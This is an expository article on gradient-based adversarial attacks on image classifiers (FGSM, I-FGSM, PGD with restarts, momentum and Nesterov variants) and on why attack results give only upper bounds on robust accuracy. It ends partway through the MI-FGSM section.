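# Projected gradient descent and Nesterov-accelerated adversarial attacks: strength, cost and what they show about robustness

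## What an adversarial attack optimises and what its result measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters those values, within a set limit, in search of a version that the classifier labels wrongly. If the search succeeds, the altered picture is an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a change a human viewer may not see can make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly.

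Such attacks are useful for security, but also for testing systems that nobody is trying to harm, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for inputs that cause one.

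Most strong attacks on neural networks follow gradients. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step as large as the perturbation limit allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed region after each. A later variant, NI-FGSM, adds momentum and a look-ahead from Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation. All three attempt to solve the same maximisation problem.

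### The loss and its gradient

For an image $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the network computes $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and returns the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the network assigns probability $p_y$ to the true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows without bound as $p_y$ approaches 0.

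If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a small change to the image moves the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0, the true class's probability falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.86. The second class now has the largest logit, so the classifier's prediction is wrong.

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a proxy for that. The predicted label must be right when the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the true class then has more than half the probability. With $K$ classes, it must be wrong when the loss is above $\log K$, because the true class then has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class has a higher one. Between those values, from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, the label can be right or wrong. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably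 without causing any more errors. For this reason, some attacks use a different objective, such as the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, and it becomes positive exactly when the label becomes wrong.

Training a network means computing how the loss changes with the network's weights, then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss changes with the input. The result, the gradient with respect to the input, has one entry for every pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, that makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, each of which tells the attacker whether raising that value raises the loss, and how steeply. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble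 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

A step along this direction pushes the true class's logit down and the other logits up, giving the most weight to the wrong classes that are already most probable. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term is close to zero and the attack may have no useful direction to follow. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

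### The limit on the change

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. So the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss, $d$ the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Mądry and colleagues set this maximisation inside a second problem, that of choosing weights which keep the loss low even at the worst $\delta$. Training on attacked images in this way is adversarial training, and most of the defended models in the literature come from some version of it.

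The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the maximum norm, the size of the largest single entry of $\delta$. In plain words, no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move by up to 8 of the original units. A value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move by the full amount at once, each in its own direction. (Some papers keep the 0–255 scale and write the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$.)

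The conventional limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, while 4/255 is common for ImageNet. A limit of 0.5 is too large to be meaningful, because an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey and no classifier can then beat guessing. Carlini and colleagues say most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at about 0.2. They also acknowledge that the set-up is a poor match for real threats, because a real attacker has no reason to respect a per-pixel limit. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under this narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though success under it is much weaker evidence that the model will withstand them.

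### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient for the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they run the attack on a surrogate, which is another network for the same task, and give the resulting images to the target. This can work because images that fool one network often fool others, including networks with a different architecture and different training data.

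The same attacks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they use the target network's gradients or those of another network. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Using the network's own gradients, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, and a 30-step attack on the CW loss reduced it to 46.8%, which is 9.3 points lower. They then ran both attacks on a separately trained copy of the network and tested the resulting images on the original. FGSM reduced accuracy to 67.0% and the CW attack only to 78.7%, so FGSM was the stronger attack by 11.7 points.

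The usual explanation is an analogy with overfitting. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), a single-step attack relies on a crude linear approximation of the surrogate's loss and so underfits it, while an iterative attack reaches a poor local maximum specific to that network. A rise in the surrogate's loss helps against the target only to the extent that the two networks share it.

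Iterative attacks do not reliably transfer worse than single-step ones. In the same experiment by Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD transferred slightly better than FGSM, reducing the target model's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 67.0% for FGSM. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found that I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, also transfers better than FGSM once it has enough iterations, and attributed the apparent overfitting to too few iterations rather than too many.

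Transfer depends only partly on how the attack behaves on the surrogate. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, it also depends on how similar the two models are near the relevant decision boundaries. The seven-step PGD attack left 50.0% accuracy when it used the target's own gradients and 64.2% when it used those of the separately trained copy. With gradients from a copy trained only on natural images, it left 86.0%, so it had little effect. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a starker case on ImageNet, where the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained model from 2020. A transfer result describes a pair of models, so readers can learn very little from it unless both are named.

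### Why robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The ideal measurement would be true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change within the limit. Nobody can compute this by brute force. Even if pixel values stay whole numbers, a budget of 8 gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up to 17 settings, and the number of combinations has nearly 3,800 digits. Djilani and colleagues also point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

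Researchers run an attack and report the model's remaining accuracy. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model once on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example that the search missed. The loss has many local maxima within the perturbation limit, and a gradient method climbs to one that may not be the highest. Because every failed search counts as a correct classification, the reported accuracy is either exactly right or too high.

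Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images before any attack. Attack A makes the model misclassify 30 of those 90, and attack B makes it misclassify 35. At least one of the attacks succeeds on 38 of the 90.

| | Images broken | Robust accuracy | Success rate over the 90 attacked | Share of all 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30 | 60% | 33.3% | 40% |
| Attack B | 35 | 55% | 38.9% | 45% |
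| A and B together | 38 | 52% | 42.2% | 48% |

True robust accuracy is at most 52%. The 60% and 55% figures are also correct upper bounds, but looser. B is the stronger attack, yet A broke 3 images that B missed. Cases like this are why Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to combine attacks image by image instead of quoting the best single average. A third attack might lower the figure again but could not raise it, because the 38 adversarial examples already found would still fool the model.

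The last two columns show how a reported attack success rate can mislead. The rate here is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, which depends on which inputs count as attacked. A succeeds on 33.3% of the 90 images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Some definitions also count the 10 images it already got wrong as successes, which raises the rate to 40%. Success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only under the second definition.

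The same arithmetic applies in real evaluations. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, the individual attacks left 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% of images correctly classified, and together they left 44.04%. The published figure for that model had been 47.04%. The attacks mostly agreed on this model, but attacks can also disagree widely. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared its own attack with a version of PGD on a model for handwritten digits, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, and the two upper bounds on robust accuracy differed by more than 22 percentage points.

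A lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which is possible for some networks, mostly those designed with such proofs in mind. One of the digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on those images is known to within 0.64 points. Most networks have no such bound, but an evaluator can still check the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack again. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

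Transfer attacks also give upper bounds on robust accuracy, though usually looser ones. The network was 78.7% accurate against the transferred CW attack, but its true robust accuracy was at most 45.8%, which was its accuracy against 20-step PGD using its own gradients.

### The unit of cost

A longer search can tighten the bound, so any comparison of attacks has to report how much computation each one used. The natural unit is a pass through the network. A forward pass computes the logits and loss for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient from the loss. Plain PGD with $T$ iterations uses $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes per image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and capped each at a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps for an attack like plain PGD.

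Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation. An attack of 100 iterations that restarts from five different points computes 500 gradients. Other attacks search over their own settings inside each run, which adds computation. The amount also depends on the code. In the same benchmark, DeepFool needed 256 forward and 255 backward passes in one software library, but 269 and 1,341 in another. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) count such uneven computing budgets among the main reasons why published robustness tests mislead.

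An attack with a stopping rule may run fewer iterations than it is set to. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, observe that a successful PGD attack often needs fewer than ten iterations, yet the standard versions in three widely used libraries run all $T$ without checking for success along the way. Two programs set to 1,000 iterations can therefore differ a hundredfold in how many they run on an easy image, though both run all 1,000 if the attack never succeeds. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls it unreasonable to give every image the same number of iterations, because images differ so much in difficulty.

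A higher iteration count does not show that one attack is stronger than another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the number of iterations and treats that number as attack strength, which is reasonable for a single attack with fixed settings. Croce and Hein call this misleading for comparisons between attacks, because the loss under PGD tends to level off after a few iterations and the remaining iterations add little.

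Attacks that make similar numbers of passes can also differ widely in running time. In the 2024 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, one library's PGD took 282 seconds on CIFAR-10 for about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. Another library's I-FGSM, which differs from PGD mainly in lacking the random start, took 692 seconds for almost the same number of passes.

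## How projected gradient descent attacks a model

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all take an image $x$, its true label $y$, a network $f$ whose gradients the attacker can compute, and a budget $\epsilon$. Each returns one altered image within the budget, which may or may not fool the network. I-FGSM repeats FGSM with smaller steps, and PGD runs the same loop from a random starting point.

### FGSM: one step of full size

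Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave FGSM its name and its formula:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attack then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. It takes one forward and one backward pass.

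Throwing away the sizes of the gradient entries looks wasteful. Under a maximum-norm limit, though, they have no bearing on the best step. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \sum_{i} g_i\,\delta_i$$

The limit confines each $\delta_i$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ independently of the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and magnitude $\epsilon$, so the attacker sets $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ and the term equals $\epsilon|g_i|$. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, which is the largest increase possible within the limit under the linear approximation. Changing a pixel with a small gradient by the full $\epsilon$ adds little to the loss,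 but it doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes the best steps under other limits. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, it covers all pixels together, and the best step follows the gradient, scaled to the permitted length. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the pixels with the steepest gradients.

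The difference is large when an image has many pixels. Suppose one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of 2 and the other 3,071 have gradients of 0.1. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the value with the largest gradient moves by $\epsilon$, raises the linearised loss by $17.4\epsilon$. The sign step raises it by $309.1\epsilon$, nearly 18 times as much, and almost all of that increase comes from values that each contribute little.

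Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a sign step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact change that does the most damage within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network that classified all ten digits, the same budget raised the error rate to 89.4%. This network, though not linear, was close enough to linear for a single step to work most of the time.

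### I-FGSM: smaller steps, with clipping after each

FGSM measures the gradient at $x$ and then travels the full distance $\epsilon$ on the strength of it. If the loss curves along the way, some pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took smaller steps and computed a new gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM:

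$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker chooses the step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $T$, and the attack outputs $x^T$. Each step ends with the clipping operation because enough small steps in one direction would otherwise take a pixel past its limit.

Clipping is what the word "projected" in PGD refers to. To project an image $v$ onto the allowed region is to find the allowed image $u$ closest to it, the one with the smallest $\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2$. Under a maximum-norm limit each $u_i$ has its own interval, so once again the attacker can solve the problem one pixel at a time. A value already inside its interval stays put, and a value outside it moves to the nearer end:

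$$u_i = \min\big(x_i+\epsilon,\ \max(x_i-\epsilon,\ v_i)\big), \qquad \text{then} \qquad u_i \leftarrow \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ u_i)\big)$$

The first clip enforces the budget, and the second enforces the valid pixel range. The second clip cannot push a pixel back outside the budget, because the original value $x_i$ lies inside both intervals. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a pixel that starts at 0.99 could rise to 1.02 under the budget alone, but the second clip stops it at 1. Projecting onto a Euclidean limit is less convenient because it means shrinking the changes to all pixels together.

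Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 with $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\epsilon+4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, which is 10 steps when $\epsilon = 8$. They chose this number by rule of thumb, so that a pixel could reach the edge of its interval without the experiments needing too much compute.

They then compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a standard network. FGSM cut accuracy roughly in half even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget had little further effect until it passed 32. I-FGSM was stronger at every budget below 48. They attribute this to FGSM adding full-strength noise everywhere, which destroys the picture at large budgets, whereas I-FGSM can make finer changes.

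### A worked example with two pixels

Consider an attack with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ on an image with only two pixels, each with value 0.50. Suppose the gradient is $(2, -0.1)$ everywhere, so its sign is always $(+1, -1)$.

| Step | After the sign step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.53, 0.47) |
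| 4 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.53, 0.47) |

The first pixel's gradient is 20 times as large as the second's, yet both pixels move by 0.01 at each step. Each of the first three steps raises the loss by 0.021, of which 0.020 comes from the first pixel. The third step reaches a corner of the allowed square, and clipping cancels the fourth entirely.

FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step. Repeating the step gains nothing when the gradient is constant, so the next example uses a loss that curves. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, and let the loss rise by $2a - 0.1b + 20ab$. The gradient is now $(2+20b,\ -0.1+20a)$, which is still $(2, -0.1)$ at the start. FGSM goes to (0.53, 0.47) as before and raises the loss by 0.045.

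I-FGSM begins the same way, with a step to (0.51, 0.49). The gradient there is $(1.8,\ 0.1)$. Its second entry has changed from negative to positive, so the attack now increases the second pixel, moving through (0.52, 0.50), (0.53, 0.51) and (0.53, 0.52) to (0.53, 0.53). The loss has risen by 0.075, the largest increase possible within the square.

### PGD: random starts and restarts

PGD keeps this loop and changes the starting point. It begins at a random point in the allowed region:

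$$x^{0} = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which consists of the two clips. The clips also bring a starting point outside the valid pixel range back into it. The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it, equivalently, as gradient descent on the negative of the loss. They say they used sign steps because these make the step size simpler to choose.

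Some authors use "PGD" for the loop without a random start. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks into interchangeable parts, treats the random start as the part unique to PGD and notes that PGD applies it only once, at the beginning.

Repeating I-FGSM with the same settings gives the same result because it always starts at $x$, but PGD starts at a random point near $x$ and can end somewhere different each time. An attacker can therefore run PGD $R$ times and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds, though each restart takes as much computation as the first run.

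The value of a restart depends on the shape of the loss. Every local maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the attack climbs to it. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out, a single run succeeds with a probability $p$ equal to the fraction of the allowed region that lies in the basin of some adversarial example. With $R$ independent starts, the chance of at least one success is

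$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

If each random start independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 5%, at least one of 20 starts succeeds 64% of the time, but if $p$ is one in a million, 20 starts raise the chance of success to only about 0.002%.

Mądry and colleagues measured the gain from random restarts on an adversarially trained network for MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after 20 runs. With 100 steps per run, it was 91.8% after one run and 89.3% after 20. A single run therefore missed adversarial examples for between 2% and 3% of the test images. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

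Starting points chosen at random in pixel space may still produce similar network outputs. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) proposes starts that spread out the outputs instead. The first such start is sometimes worse than an ordinary random one because its direction may be useless, but over many restarts these starts lowered accuracy further than ordinary ones in every setting the paper tested.

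### The case for a "universal first-order adversary"

Even with restarts, PGD finds local maxima, and a much higher one might lie elsewhere. To look for signs of this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks, using a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They started from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising.

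For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without extreme outliers. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the region would be, and the angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along a straight line from one maximum to another, though it stayed well above its value at a random point. The landscape therefore had many separate peaks of similar height.

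They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. Such an attacker is called a first-order adversary, because gradients are first derivatives. Nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so they argued that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand a wide range of attacks, including every approach then in use. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is considered secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it.

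They also showed experimentally that their PGD-trained networks resisted the other attacks they tried. This evidence is weaker than it seems. For example, their CW attack was PGD run on the CW loss, so it closely resembled the attack used in training.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger losses could exist. Their experiments suggested only that such maxima were hard to find with first-order methods. In their introduction, they were less cautious and described PGD as the strongest attack that uses local first-order information. Later papers often omitted the caveat. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) states that PGD "is shown to be" the universal first-order adversary and that PGD-trained networks are robust to any first-order attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes to Mądry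 and colleagues the view that PGD can find the worst-case change within the limit, which goes well beyond their conjecture.

### Why similar final losses do not rule out a better point

Even 100,000 starts can miss much higher maxima. If none of the runs reaches one, the basin formula gives 95% confidence only that the basins of such maxima fill less than about 3 parts in 100,000 of the allowed region. In 3,072 dimensions, a set can be wide in every direction and still fill a far smaller fraction than that. For example, a box with sides 99% as long as those of the allowed region has $0.99^{3072}$ of its volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

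The loss is only a proxy for whether the model predicts the wrong label, so attack runs that end with similar losses could include both successes and failures.

*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) tested the inference directly. On two images, PGD found no adversarial example from 100,000 random starts, while the paper's method, interval attack, found more than 50,000 from the same starts. Interval attack first computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over an area of inputs, uses the slope of those bounds to move to a promising area, and runs ordinary PGD from there. *MixTrain* (2018) uses the same idea and reports success rates up to 40% higher than with random starts.

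Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as first-order. Both papers describe their attack as first-order, but bounds over an area contain more information than the gradient at a point, so one could argue that the conjecture's original wording doesn't cover the attack. That argument doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the network is robust, because adversarial examples existed for both images and 100,000 runs of PGD had produced no sign of them. Two images are too few to show how often this happens.

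Exact verification gives a better idea of the frequency. Tjeng and colleagues rewrote small networks as systems of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For four MNIST networks with the same architecture and training method, each trained for a different budget, the solver settled every test image:

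| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was almost exact at the smallest budget but missed adversarial examples for nearly one image in ten at the largest. These networks were trained on a mathematical bound on the loss instead of on PGD images. For a network trained against PGD, the gap was 0.71 points at a budget of 0.1.

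Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD missed when it ran from a single random start. It nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough to fool the network, but its success rate fell sharply when the smallest sufficient change was close to $\epsilon$. In those cases, adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the allowed region, near its edge, and few starting points lead there. More restarts would presumably have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

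Methods that do not follow the loss gradient can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, on MNIST images where PGD had failed, and found adversarial examples about 30% of the time. This result does not contradict the conjecture about first-order attackers.

No solver can compute the exact robustness of large adversarially trained networks, so the best check on the conjecture is a stronger set of attacks. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by only 3 percentage points. The conjecture held up fairly well as a rough description of how that model behaves under known attacks.

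PGD can also fail completely. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested that placing a network's adversarial examples close to the edge of the budget could make it appear robust under PGD. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used similar networks to test verification software. It trained 26 small networks on random data, with 10 to 75 numbers per input, so that each would mislabel ten chosen points near the edge but resist attack everywhere else. It then searched for adversarial examples with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or 5 million gradients per input.

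PGD failed to find 206 of the 260 planted examples. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly labelled point in two of the networks. It averaged less than 0.001, while the perturbation budgets were 0.2 and 0.5. The result shows that PGD can miss an existing adversarial example from all 1,000 random starts, even when the input has only ten dimensions. But they built the networks to defeat PGD and discarded every case where it succeeded, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such points are in ordinary models.

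## How the Nesterov variant changes the update

PGD uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. MI-FGSM, the momentum version of I-FGSM, keeps a running sum of gradients and moves according to the sign of the sum. NI-FGSM keeps the same kind of sum but computes each new gradient at a point ahead of the current input, in the direction of the sum. Both changes come from general optimisation theory and predate adversarial attacks by decades.

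### Momentum and the look-ahead in ordinary optimisation

Suppose the aim is to maximise a function $F$. Plain gradient ascent moves from $x^t$ by $\eta\,\nabla F(x^t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method of 1964 adds a velocity $v$ that carries over from one step to the next:

$$v^{t+1} = \mu\,v^{t} + \eta\,\nabla F(x^{t}), \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + v^{t+1}$$

The decay factor $\mu$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity carries over to the next step. With $\mu = 0.9$ and a constant gradient, the velocity builds up to ten times the plain step, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$. If the gradient reverses at every step, successive contributions partly cancel and the size of the velocity settles at about half the plain step. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions where successive gradients agree and reduces zigzagging where they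 don't. It can also carry the search across a small dip that would stop plain gradient ascent.

The drawback is overshooting. Near a peak, the velocity still reflects the slope further back, so the search can run past the top before new gradients turn it round. Yurii Nesterov's method of 1983 computes the gradient at the point that the old velocity alone would reach:

$$v^{t+1} = \mu\,v^{t} + \eta\,\nabla F(x^{t} + \mu v^{t}), \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + v^{t+1}$$

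If the look-ahead point is past the peak, the gradient there points back, so the search starts to slow down before it passes the peak.

An equivalent form, which Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism and improved Nesterov*, uses as the basis of an attack, makes the braking easier to see. Write $y^t = x^t + \mu v^t$ for the look-ahead point and $w^{t+1} = y^{t+1} - y^t$ for its movement. Then

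$$w^{t+1} = \mu\,w^{t} + \eta\,\nabla F(y^{t}) + \mu\eta\,\big[\nabla F(y^{t}) - \nabla F(y^{t-1})\big]$$

The first two terms are ordinary momentum. The bracketed term is the change in the gradient since the previous step, so it opposes the movement when the slope is flattening and adds to it when the slope is getting steeper. A change in gradient over a short distance approximates a second derivative, so the method uses some information about curvature without computing second derivatives.

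### What Nesterov's guarantee requires

Nesterov's method is best known for a proof about minimising convex functions, which is equivalent to maximising concave ones. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, so it can't have separate peaks. The proof also requires $F$ to be smooth, meaning that its gradients at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points.

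Let $F^*$ be the maximum and $R$ the distance from the starting point to it. After $k$ steps of size $1/L$, plain gradient ascent guarantees

$$F^* - F(x^k) \le \frac{L R^2}{2k}$$

while Nesterov's method, with a decay factor that rises towards 1 on a set schedule, guarantees

$$F^* - F(x^k) \le \frac{2 L R^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

The error bound therefore falls as $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$. Cutting it to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps with plain gradient ascent but about 10 times as many with Nesterov's method.

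Attacks on neural networks meet almost none of these conditions. The loss is not concave in the input, since the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at many separate maxima, which a concave function doesn't have. Li accepts that this rules out any guarantee of finding the global maximum. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) call the smoothness condition far from satisfied for deep networks. Attacks also keep the momentum decay factor constant, whereas most convergence proofs for momentum, as Long, Tao and colleagues point out, need it to change over time, rising towards 1 in some proofs and falling towards 0 in others.

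The sign function causes a separate problem, even when the loss is concave. For example, suppose two pixels change by $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $-|a-b| - 0.5\,|a+b|$, which has its only peak at (0, 0). An attack starts at (0.03, 0) and takes steps of 0.01. The gradient is $(-1.5,\ 0.5)$, so the sign step moves to (0.02, 0.01) and then to (0.01, 0.02). There the gradient becomes $(0.5,\ -1.5)$ and the attack goes back to (0.02, 0.01). Every step raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.03 and the attack never reaches the peak. Smaller steps would bring $a$ and $b$ closer together but would not change their sum. A step along the gradient itself would reduce the sum, because it would lower one pixel by more than it raised the other, but the sign function discards this difference in size.

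Attacks also use few iterations. The early papers on momentum attacks used ten, and at $k = 10$ Nesterov's bound is only about a third of the bound for plain gradient descent. At $k = 1{,}000$ it would be 250 times smaller. Both are worst-case bounds, so Nesterov's method may not be ahead after ten steps, even on a suitable function.

Long and colleagues noted that nobody had published a convergence analysis for either MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM. The theorem gives no reason to expect NI-FGSM to find a higher loss than PGD, so the case for the attack has to come from experiments.

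### The MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM updates

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM. It starts at the original image with $g^0 = 0$ and repeats two lines:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\,g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\|_1}$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The first line divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to the accumulated gradient. Dong and colleagues normalise because they saw the gradient's size vary between iterations. In a two-class problem, for example, if the gradients of the logits stayed the same, the cross-entropy gradient would grow 90-fold as the true class's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.10, and the later gradients would far outweigh the earlier ones. After normalisation, each gradient has the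 same L1 norm when it is added.

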